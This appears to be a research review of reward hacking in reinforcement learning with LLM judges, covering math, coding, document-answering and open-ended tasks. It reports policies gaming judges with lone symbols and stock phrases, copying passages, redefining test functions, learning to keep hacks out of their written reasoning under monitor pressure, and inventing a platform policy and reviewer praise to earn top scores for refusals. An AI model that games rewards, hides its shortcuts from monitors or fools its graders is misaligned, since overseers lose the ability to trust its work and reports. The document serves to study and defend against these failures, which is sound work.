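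Those 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs each started from a freshly seeded policy with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure ranked them differently from one of its two factors. In four of these runs, the policy first exploited the pattern it produced more often, although the judge accepted the other one more readily (in one pair, 90% against 61%). In the other two, the policy first exploited the pattern the judge accepted more readily, although it produced that pattern about a quarter less often. The researchers had recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

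Testing the judge alone is still useful. The false-positive rate predicted which patterns a policy would exploit at all nearly as well as exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.974 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

Exposure may also explain why, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a policy exploited a small judge only after fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate. Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. When the researchers used the fine-tuned judge with a rule-based checker to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had started writing single symbols and long stretches of gibberish. The same training with the original judge had no such problem.

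Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted their lone symbol on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%. On hard problems, their policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how exploitable these judges are, as it was for Mahmoud and colleagues' judging errors on rubric criteria.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies and conclude that flaws a policy can learn to trigger can do far more harm than random errors. In one of those studies, a policy trained with the reward reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a math test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, a planted flaw that rewarded one word cut accuracy from 86% to below 1%.

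### Why only hard problems

Every case of exploitation in the main runs came from training on hard problems. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, 7 had exploitation only in the run on hard problems, and none had it only in the run on easy problems. Some patterns on the easy set had exposures as high as 9.4 but did not lead to exploitation.

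The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, so their leniency can't explain the gap. Lyu and colleagues trace it to GRPO's comparison within a group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An exploit that is the only accepted answer of the eight has an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge also accepts four correct answers, the advantage drops to 0.7. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was roughly 2.6 times as large on the hard set.

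The judge also rejects most exploits some of the time, which matters more on easy problems. A pattern's average advantage is proportional to $\text{FPR} - q$, the rate at which the judge accepts the pattern minus the average pass rate on the problem. If the judge accepts a pattern half the time, the pattern scores above average on hard problems, where 20% of answers pass, and below average on easy ones, where about 64% do. On the easy problems, the update then discourages the exploit even if nobody patches the judge.

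The two sets came partly from different collections of problems, so difficulty may not fully explain the result. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found a similar effect in coding. Easier training problems slowed and reduced reward hacking, and extending the runs from 400 to 800 steps didn't bring it back. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested existing models on puzzle games without further training, and most of them cheated more often as the games got harder.

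Starting training with easy problems doesn't necessarily help. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that coding runs ordered from easy to hard reached widespread hacking sooner than runs with many other orders. They suggest this happens because the hard problems arrive together late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Leaving out the hard problems would avoid this, but a policy can probably learn the most from them.

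### Blocking one pattern

To simulate a patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the hard-problem runs with one pattern blocked. A rule-based detector rejected every answer that fit the pattern, and the judge scored the rest as before. The researchers chose runs where exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different outcomes after the block, and again recorded the predictions in advance.

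In two runs, the pattern that the judge accepted most often was blocked. This didn't change the outcome, because the policy exploited a different pattern, the same one as in the original run.

In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. Exploitation started 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other. The researchers evaluated the policy only every 10 steps, so these delays amount to one or two evaluations. With the fine-tuned judge from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the policy moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted.

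The prediction failed with the other judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The next pattern by exposure, text posing as a system message, never spread. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's answers in general, so the policy gained almost nothing by writing it. The policy instead exploited the third-ranked pattern, an answer that claims special authority for being correct.

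Exposure therefore ranked the eventual winner first in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate never did. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that subtracts the judge's average acceptance rate before multiplying. In the fourth run, this score correctly ranked the system-message pattern lower but still put another pattern ahead of the eventual winner, so it was also right in three of the four runs.

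The short delays fit the timing of the main runs, where exploitation began at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure of the winning pattern. If four patterns have exposures of 5, 4, 2.5 and 1, exploitation should start around step 56. Blocking the top pattern moves the start to about step 70, blocking the top two moves it to 112, and blocking the top three moves it to 280. A single patch adds little delay when the next pattern has a similar exposure, and most of the delay comes from the last patch.

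The predicted steps are rough. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation started at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The formula also comes from only one training setup. Deng and colleagues collected 325 coding runs and found that the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem affected when hacking took over, even with the same starting policy. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach that point.

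The first exploit may not last. In four runs, the policy first adopted whichever of two planted patterns the judge accepted less often. In three of those runs, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. Once an exploit fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate rises to that of the exploit, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still become more common. Blocking the judge's worst flaw may therefore help later in a run, even if it doesn't change what the policy exploits first.

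### From a block to a prompt edit

Baldo and colleagues also saw new faults appear after they retrained a reward model on the old ones. The math experiments add a way to choose what to fix. A developer can sample answers from the current policy and, for each suspicious pattern, multiply how often it appears by how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues needed about 4,000 samples for each policy and problem set, about 5% of the answers in one training run. After editing the prompt, the developer should measure both rates again, because the policy has changed since training began and the new wording may have changed the judge's other verdicts.

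The detector was a best case for a patch because it rejected every instance of a pattern and didn't change how the judge treated other answers. A new sentence in the judge prompt might only cut acceptance of a pattern from 60% to 20%, which divides its exposure by three.

General instructions can fail almost completely. The prompt for four of the seven judges already included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, with a random string as the example. Yet Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which also checked replies for penalties in the counseling and story experiments, accepted a lone symbol as the correct answer to 84.7% of the problems. With the same prompt, a later model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. A more specific instruction, such as one to reject any answer without a number or expression, might have helped the older judge, but the researchers didn't try one.

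A policy can also keep an exploit and reword it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes 100 rounds of optimization and patching in simulated settings that included drug patents and credit cards. New loopholes accumulated throughout, and later outputs often kept an old exploit while complying with the patch's literal text. Many of the patches targeted visible features of the exploit and left intact whatever made it work.

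The planted patterns limit how far the masking results generalize. They replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, so several other exploits were already common enough to replace one as soon as it was blocked. In an ordinary policy, the next exploit may be hundreds of times rarer, and a patch could last for the rest of training. The six runs with two patterns used only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, but nobody blocked a pattern in those runs. A larger policy might also find exploits outside the 14 known types, which this kind of audit would miss. All the evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems with whole-number answers. Each of the four masked runs also reuses the judge, starting policy and random seed of an earlier run.

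### Flaws that rewording didn't reliably fix

Policies also find such exploits when researchers haven't planted them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were the same stock opening phrase with no solution after it. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's answers correct.

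The researchers then gave a range of judges ten empty answers of this kind, on five sets of math and general questions. These are the average false-positive rates for some of the judges, all of them from 2024 and 2025:

| Judge | Empty answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was fooled five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the one they were asked to check. The standard prompt already told judges to answer "no" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

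Removing the question from the prompt makes it harder for a judge to do that. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

Even in math, how well the fix works depends on the rest of the prompt. With the question removed, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the stock opening phrase on about 12% of the harder problems. When Lyu and colleagues removed the question but used a different prompt and different problems, the same judge accepted the phrase 86% of the time. One possible reason is that their prompt let the judge write before giving its verdict, while the other allowed only a "yes" or "no".

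Reasoning didn't protect this judge. Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts from each. The false positive rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. For the smaller Llama judge, it halved to 42.5% on the harder math problems. Most of these errors evidently weren't random, so voting alone could do little to reduce them.

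Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as incorrect. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary judging examples. Its average false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, although none of the ten test answers was in the training data. Its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the original model.

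Most of that improvement came from the ordinary examples. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same model on those 160,000 alone, already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. The additional 20,000 mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%. Fine-tuning isn't always safe, though, since it made the judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness* easier to exploit. Zhao and colleagues didn't use their retrained judge to train a policy, so they don't know whether a policy would have found a new way to fool it.

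A list of forbidden phrases would be an easier fix, but it would probably miss some phrases that fool judges. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences and words for ones closely similar to three phrases known to fool judges. They tested six of these, and one fooled GPT-4o on half of the grade-school problems.

### How the type of flaw affects timing and detection

Flaws in rubric judges are usually subtler than accepting a lone symbol. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) introduced CHERRL, a test environment in which researchers choose the flaw. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer satisfies a planted preference. Because the two scores stay separate, researchers can see when the policy starts to gain the bonus at the expense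 of its rubric score.

Wang and colleagues planted four preferences (particular words, a fixed structure, polite closings and self-praise) one at a time on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The policy never took up polite closings in the instruction task or the fixed structure in medical answers, which they attribute to how rare these are in those settings.

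| Planted preference | Task | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 482 | 332 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 | 454 | Missed |
| Fixed structure | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 383 | 283 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 | 86 | Missed |
| Polite closings | Medical | 68 | 1.02 | 75 | Missed |
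| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 132 | 169 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, and a ratio above 1 means it's more common in good ones. Hacking generally started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature which tends to accompany good answers spreads along with them before the bonus matters much. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the rubric score discouraged it at first. By Lyu and colleagues' account, hacking would also start earlier if the feature were simply more frequent, and with only six runs it's hard to separate the two effects.

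Larger bonuses also made hacking start earlier. When the bonus rewarded particular words in medical answers, hacking started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. A prompt edit that makes a judge somewhat less lenient toward a flaw would probably also delay the exploit. Hacking that started late still did harm. The medical policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below the untrained model's 42.8, while training without a planted preference reached 47.4.

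Wang and colleagues also tested ways of finding the hacking in the training logs. An AI agent could compare answers from different steps and run its own statistics, but couldn't see the two separate scores. In five of the six runs, its estimate of when the hacking started was within 16 steps of the reference. The estimate was furthest off for the fixed structure, which spread so gradually that the researchers put its start anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

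The simpler monitor read three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 points in training and judged each point separately. It missed all three medical runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help. Like the counseling policy's "Okay", a polite closing stands out only across many answers. The researchers tested the detectors only on the six runs that contained a hack, so they did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm and lead a developer to patch a working judge.

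## When penalties backfire: document answers, code and written reasoning

The penalties that Baldo and colleagues added during training improved their counseling and story-writing policies. In other experiments, a penalty led the policy into a worse habit, made it less capable, or trained it to stop mentioning what it was doing.

### Copying the documents instead of answering

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from passages found by searching a collection of documents. Developers often have no correct answer to compare against, so they use a reference-free judge, which checks the answer only against the question and the passages. RAGAS Faithfulness, a common reference-free measure, uses a model to split the answer into claims and reports the share that the passages support.

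Calling such a judge for every rollout is expensive. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) instead trained policies on lexical proxies, which are formulas that stand in for the judge's criteria by matching words. Some rewarded overlap between the answer and the passages. An answer that copies a passage word for word gets the most overlap, and a reference-free judge would also rate it as highly faithful, since the passage supports everything in it. Because no LLM judge supplied the reward, the results apply to judge-based training only to the extent that the judge has the same weakness.

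Nagori tested two precautions, text cleaning and a capped penalty for bad formatting, in a two-by-two experiment with six matched random seeds. The rate of verbatim copying was 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 with cleaning alone. Because the seeds were matched, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

*Read Before You Use* (2026), on models that answer questions from visual memory, gives the formula for a typical penalty with a limit, in this case for length:

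$$\ell = -\frac{1}{2} \min\left(1, \frac{\max(0, L - 2G)}{2G}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of words in the answer and $G$ the number in the reference answer. If the reference has 20 words, an answer of up to 40 words loses nothing, one of 60 words loses 0.25, and one of 80 words loses 0.5, as does one of 400. This cap is fairly safe when the rest of the reward is a judge's score for correctness, as it is there, because the extra 320 words don't make an answer more correct. It's riskier when extra text earns reward, as copied text does under a word-matching formula.

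A capped penalty can increase copying, as a small example with invented scores shows. Nagori's policies could also game the scoring by repeating the question inside tags. Suppose a group has one ordinary answer, one with a tagged copy of the question, and one made of copied passages, and each format fault carries a 0.1 penalty.

| Answer | Word-matching score | Format faults | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, penalty capped at 0.3 | Advantage, no cap |
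|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | 0.5 | 0 | −1.37 | −0.71 | +0.98 |
| Own words, question repeated in tags | 0.8 | 4 | +0.39 | −0.71 | +0.39 |
| Copied passages | 0.9 | 8 | +0.98 | +1.41 | −1.37 |

Without a penalty, the update reinforces both the tagged answer and the copied one. The capped penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward for each, so the tagged answer drops to the level of the ordinary one and only the copied answer stays above the mean. Because of the cap, the copied answer's last five faults add no penalty. Without it, the copied answer would have the lowest reward in the group. The capped penalty also brings the three rewards closer together, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the copied answer's advantage rises.

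Once every answer in a group copies, they all lose the same 0.3, so the penalty has no effect. The answers then differ only in their word-matching score, which is highest for the one that copies most.

### What copying did to accuracy

PubMedQA is a set of biomedical research questions with known answers. Policies trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21 accuracy on it, compared with 0.51 for the base model. Nagori counted only answers that the policy stated itself, so a copied passage containing the right answer earned no credit. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). The 0.21 is an average over trained policies, so it doesn't isolate how much the format penalty reduced accuracy.

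Accuracy fell because copied text replaced the answer. When the policy answered first and copied afterwards, the response still contained the answer and was just longer to read. Repeating the question in tags didn't reduce accuracy either, so if the format penalty did push policies from tags to copying, as in the example, it made their responses worse.

A developer who relied on the judge's averages could easily have missed this. RAGAS Faithfulness returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. The average excludes unscored answers, so the share of answers that received a score is worth reporting alongside it.

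Copying also appeared in three model families, on a general-domain benchmark, and under every tested reward weighting that gave credit for overlap. It occurred every time with papers published after a model's training cutoff, so the model could not have been reciting them from memory.

An alternative is to penalize copying directly. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports adding such a penalty when training Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for answers whose sentences are supported by the documents. Copying fell from 72.8% to 11.8%, but the share of vacuous text rose from 18.1% to 67.4%, and the policy declined to answer 64.5% of questions, compared with none without the penalty. It still scored 92.0 on the support reward, down from 98.9. A refusal contains almost nothing that could lack support, so refusing was an easy way to avoid both the copy penalty and the original check.

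The researchers also tried a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It kept copying at the starting level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and the models refused more often. The two penalties led to some shortcut in about nine out of ten cases across combinations of models and document collections.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* attributes part of the problem to GRPO giving every token in an answer the same advantage. In one example, an answer contains a copied sentence, a vacuous sentence and a properly grounded sentence. The answer earns the full reward, and GRPO gives all three sentences an advantage of +0.5. The paper proposes scoring each sentence separately, with +1.0 for the grounded sentence and −1.0 for each of the others. This directly reinforces writing grounded sentences, which a deduction from the whole answer doesn't do.

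### Penalizing flagged code or dropping it

A developer can drop a faulty answer from the update instead of subtracting points from it, so that the answer is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Wong, Engels and Nanda study this choice in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, mainly with programming problems. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, gets 3 points for code that passes the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A flaw in the setup lets the policy's code redefine the function that runs the tests, so a program can pass without solving the problem.

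Suppose a group has two cheating programs, two correct ones and four honest failures that compile. The detector catches one cheat, misses the other, and wrongly flags one correct program. The penalty is 3 points. These are the distances from the group's mean, before any division by the standard deviation:

| Program | No detector | Flagged programs penalized | Flagged programs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
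| Cheat, caught | +1.5 | −0.75 | No effect |
| Cheat, missed | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2.0 |
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2.0 |
| Correct, wrongly flagged | +1.5 | −0.75 | No effect |
| Honest failure (each of four) | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1.0 |

The total push towards cheating is 3.0 without a detector, 2.0 with dropping and 1.5 with the penalty. The total push towards correct programs falls by the same amounts. Penalizing has a stronger effect than dropping because it discourages whatever the detector catches, so a false alarm also does more damage.

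The project's first experiments, in 2025, showed this trade-off in training. Each setup had three runs of 200 steps, and the penalty was as large as the reward for passing. Without a detector, the trained policies cheated on about 79% of test problems. With a perfect detector, penalizing reduced cheating to about zero and dropping reduced it to 0.9%. To the researchers' surprise, both methods produced policies that programmed better than those trained on a version without the loophole.

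Dropping cheating answers from every update still left a little cheating. Some programs solved the problem and also redefined the test function. The detector didn't count these as cheating, so they kept their reward, and redefining the function became more common. Penalizing outright cheating seems to have limited this behavior too.

The researchers then randomly flipped some of the perfect detector's labels to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%. Penalizing still reduced cheating more than dropping did, but it also reduced coding ability more at the same detector accuracy. At 70%, the penalties probably also discouraged good parts of the policy's programs, since GRPO can't identify which lines caused a deduction.

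### Ten runs instead of three

The November 2026 experiments are more reliable, with ten runs per setup and 400 steps each. Wong and colleagues again simulated detectors with random errors, this time at 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy. Coding performance after training broadly followed the average rewards for cheating and for an honest attempt. With the 90% detector, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, assuming the policy solves about 35% of problems when cheating starts to spread.

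Both numbers follow from a 3-point penalty. A cheating program earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them 90% of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.5 plus 3 points in 35% of cases, or 1.55 on average, and false alarms on one attempt in ten take away 0.3. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Detector accuracy | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
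| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 |

With the 70% detector, cheating earns more than an honest attempt, even though the detector catches most of it. Even with the 90% detector, an honest attempt earns more only if the policy solves more than 20% of the problems. The untrained model solved around 12%, so cheating would still have earned more early in a run. That may be why one of the three 2025 runs with a penalty from a 90% detector ended in cheating.

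The results for real detectors changed the most between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier run on the policy's internal activations, prevented cheating in every run. The probe was about 80% accurate, yet it outperformed the more accurate simulated detector. In 2026, most runs with a probe penalty ended in cheating, as did most runs with a penalty from an LLM judge, Qwen3-235B. Policies trained with the judge penalty ended up slightly better at coding than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe penalty ended up slightly worse. Both were far behind a policy trained without the loophole.

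Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. This is probably because the simulated detectors' errors were random, which left no pattern for the policy to learn.

The two rounds contradict each other less than they seem to, because the 2025 probe was trained on examples of this loophole, while the 2026 probe was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on cheating programs from the same environment, its penalty suppressed cheating again. The judge prompt in these runs described reward hacking only in general terms, so the nearest equivalent for an LLM judge would be to add a criterion that describes the specific fault.

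In the newer work, stronger interventions still suppressed more cheating, but they were also more likely to teach the policy to get past the detector. If the penalty is large or the detector flags answers often, its verdict starts to dominate the reward, and avoiding a flag becomes more valuable than solving the problem. In 2025 the main argument for dropping flagged answers instead of penalizing them was that it preserved coding ability. Dropping them also gives the policy less information about the detector.

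### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes state in it that they are about to take a shortcut. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for chain of thought, meaning this written reasoning) reported that a second model could catch far more reward hacking in coding by reading the reasoning than by looking only at actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor a stronger reasoning model this way. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure was low. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of the study, under more pressure such penalties can fail to stop the hacking and make the reasoning less open about it.

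Google has since published figures on a run of this kind. Its safety and security report for Gemini 4 Argon, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes training that put direct pressure on the written reasoning, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analyzed a small existing run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of such training.

| Over the course of training | Change |
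|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but this probably reflects briefer or vaguer mentions much more than fewer hacks. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone reading only the reasoning might have concluded that the shortcuts were disappearing.

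If the pressure came from a penalty on reasoning that mentions shortcuts, a model that takes a shortcut and mentions it gets the reward for the solution minus the penalty, while one that doesn't mention it gets the full reward. Avoiding the shortcut also escapes the penalty, but then the model has to solve the problem properly, which it may not be able to do and which is much harder to learn than leaving out a sentence.

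Google compared this with a similar run done after the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, though it compares only two runs and isn't a controlled experiment with repeats. The quoted passage doesn't specify how Google scored the reasoning or whether an LLM judge did it, but a penalty would create the same incentive either way, because the incentive depends on which text the penalty covers.

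### How large, how often and on which text

The coding example gives a rough way to choose a penalty's size. Let $c$ be the reward for passing, $s$ the share of problems the policy can solve honestly, $a$ the detector's accuracy on both cheating and honest programs, and $d$ the penalty. An honest attempt earns more on average than cheating if

$$d > \frac{c\,(1 - s)}{2a - 1}$$

With 3 points for passing and a 35% solve rate, the penalty has to exceed about 2.4 points if the detector is 90% accurate and 4.9 if it is 70% accurate. At 50% accuracy, no penalty is large enough. But with a 4.9-point penalty, a correct program that the detector wrongly flags scores −1.4, while an honest failure scores 0.5, and a 70% accurate detector wrongly flags three correct programs in ten. A developer in that position would do better to improve the detector or make the training problems easier than to keep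 raising the penalty.

If a fault can get worse by degrees, the penalty should keep growing with it, and capping the penalty is safe only beyond the point where making the fault worse stops earning more reward.

False alarms matter more as training succeeds. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. When half the answers cheat, about 95% of its flags are right. When only 1% cheat, about 85% of its flags are wrong, so most penalties fall on honest work. Dropping flagged answers then becomes more attractive than penalizing them, although a penalty may still be justified if the fault is dangerous. A developer has to measure the false-alarm rate again on recent answers, because a figure from before training is a poor basis for estimating the proportion of flags that are wrong later.

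Of the policy's output, the judge should see only the text that the user will rely on. When the policy answers from documents, passages it copies shouldn't count as its own answer. When it reasons in writing, the reward shouldn't depend on that reasoning, but a separate model can still read it and alert the developer to a loophole. The developer can then close the loophole in the task or add a criterion for the final answer.

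That doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that penalties on outputs alone may also make reasoning less open.

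## Replacing the judge or its procedure: reasoning judges, a swapped judge and debate

Adding a criterion or a penalty does little if the judge can't apply it. A developer can then keep the rubric and change the judge model, or the steps it follows before giving a verdict. On Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, a stronger judge gave far less undeserved credit than a weak one. Other experiments from 2026 tested more specific changes, one of which only made the reward hacking harder to detect.

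### Judges that reason before they score

A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before it gives a score, while a non-reasoning judge gives the score immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two as sources of reward for requests that have no answer key, such as those for essays or advice. They had GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, score about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9.

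They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the number directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning along with its score. They then practised with GRPO. A judge that predicted $\hat{s}$ when the reference judge had given $s$ earned

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

so an error of 3 points earned 0.89 and an error of 9 earned nothing. Each finished judge then supplied the reward for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

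Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked it. Most ended up with the full 9 points from the judge used in training, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then collapsed. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the collapse. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

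As with the rubric and math judges, accuracy on ordinary answers did not reveal this problem. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
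| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |

The second row is directly relevant to prompt editing. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the non-reasoning judge was given that rubric both during its own training and when scoring the policy. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge more often than any other judge in the table did, but the policy still hacked it.

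A likely reason is that a judge with no room to check an answer has to rely on features that usually go with good answers, and a policy can learn to produce those features without making its answers good. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning before scoring also led to worse hacking than those that wrote 200, and on average the best policies came from judges that wrote nearly 1,000.

### High scores for refusing to answer

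With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the policies' scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The scores alone looked like success, and Liu and colleagues then read the policies' answers.

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The trained Llama-3.1-8B model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line that looked like the end of its answer, praise for the refusal that read as if an outside reviewer had written it, and the text of an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The reference judge treated the invented policy as real in its reasoning and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The model used the same strategy consistently across the 100 answers the researchers inspected.

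The judge prompt already marked where the answer began and ended, and included a rule to treat manipulative answers as very poor. The researchers reworked the prompt's format, content and structure and added rules aimed at this trick, but the reference judge still failed to detect it. Describing a fault precisely in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will recognise it. The researchers tested these edits only on answers from a finished policy, not in a new training run. GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025, so a current model might do better with the same wording.

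The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons and 39.1% of those on hard prompts. Of the 28 existing models listed, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher on creative writing. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that picked the better of two answers, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3. Its answers restated the user's request with extra requirements that the answers met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's own requirements and mark the other answer down.

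The reasoning judges succeeded by the study's own measure, the policy's score from the reference judge. But a reference judge reveals an exploit only if it doesn't share the training judge's weakness. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because when the training judge hadn't imitated the reference judge's reasoning, the policy's exploits failed on the reference judge and its score fell. Imitation may have passed on weaknesses as well as skill. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B also come from the same company, which may partly explain why the exploit worked on both.

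Judges from different companies can also accept the same wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on grade-school math problems, using its own verdicts as the reward, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the policy's wrong answers to other models. Training had raised the share accepted by a Llama judge from 48% to 57%, and by a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%. A panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

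A stronger judge is therefore useful for showing that a policy has got worse, but a high score from it is weak evidence that the policy has improved. Counts that don't depend on a judge, such as length, repeated phrases and refusals, are a useful extra check. The refusal rate alone would have revealed the problem with Liu and colleagues' policy.

### How much a larger judge helps

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, isolated the effect of size by training the same small policies on grade-school math with judges from several families. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which started out solving 33% of the test problems:

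| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
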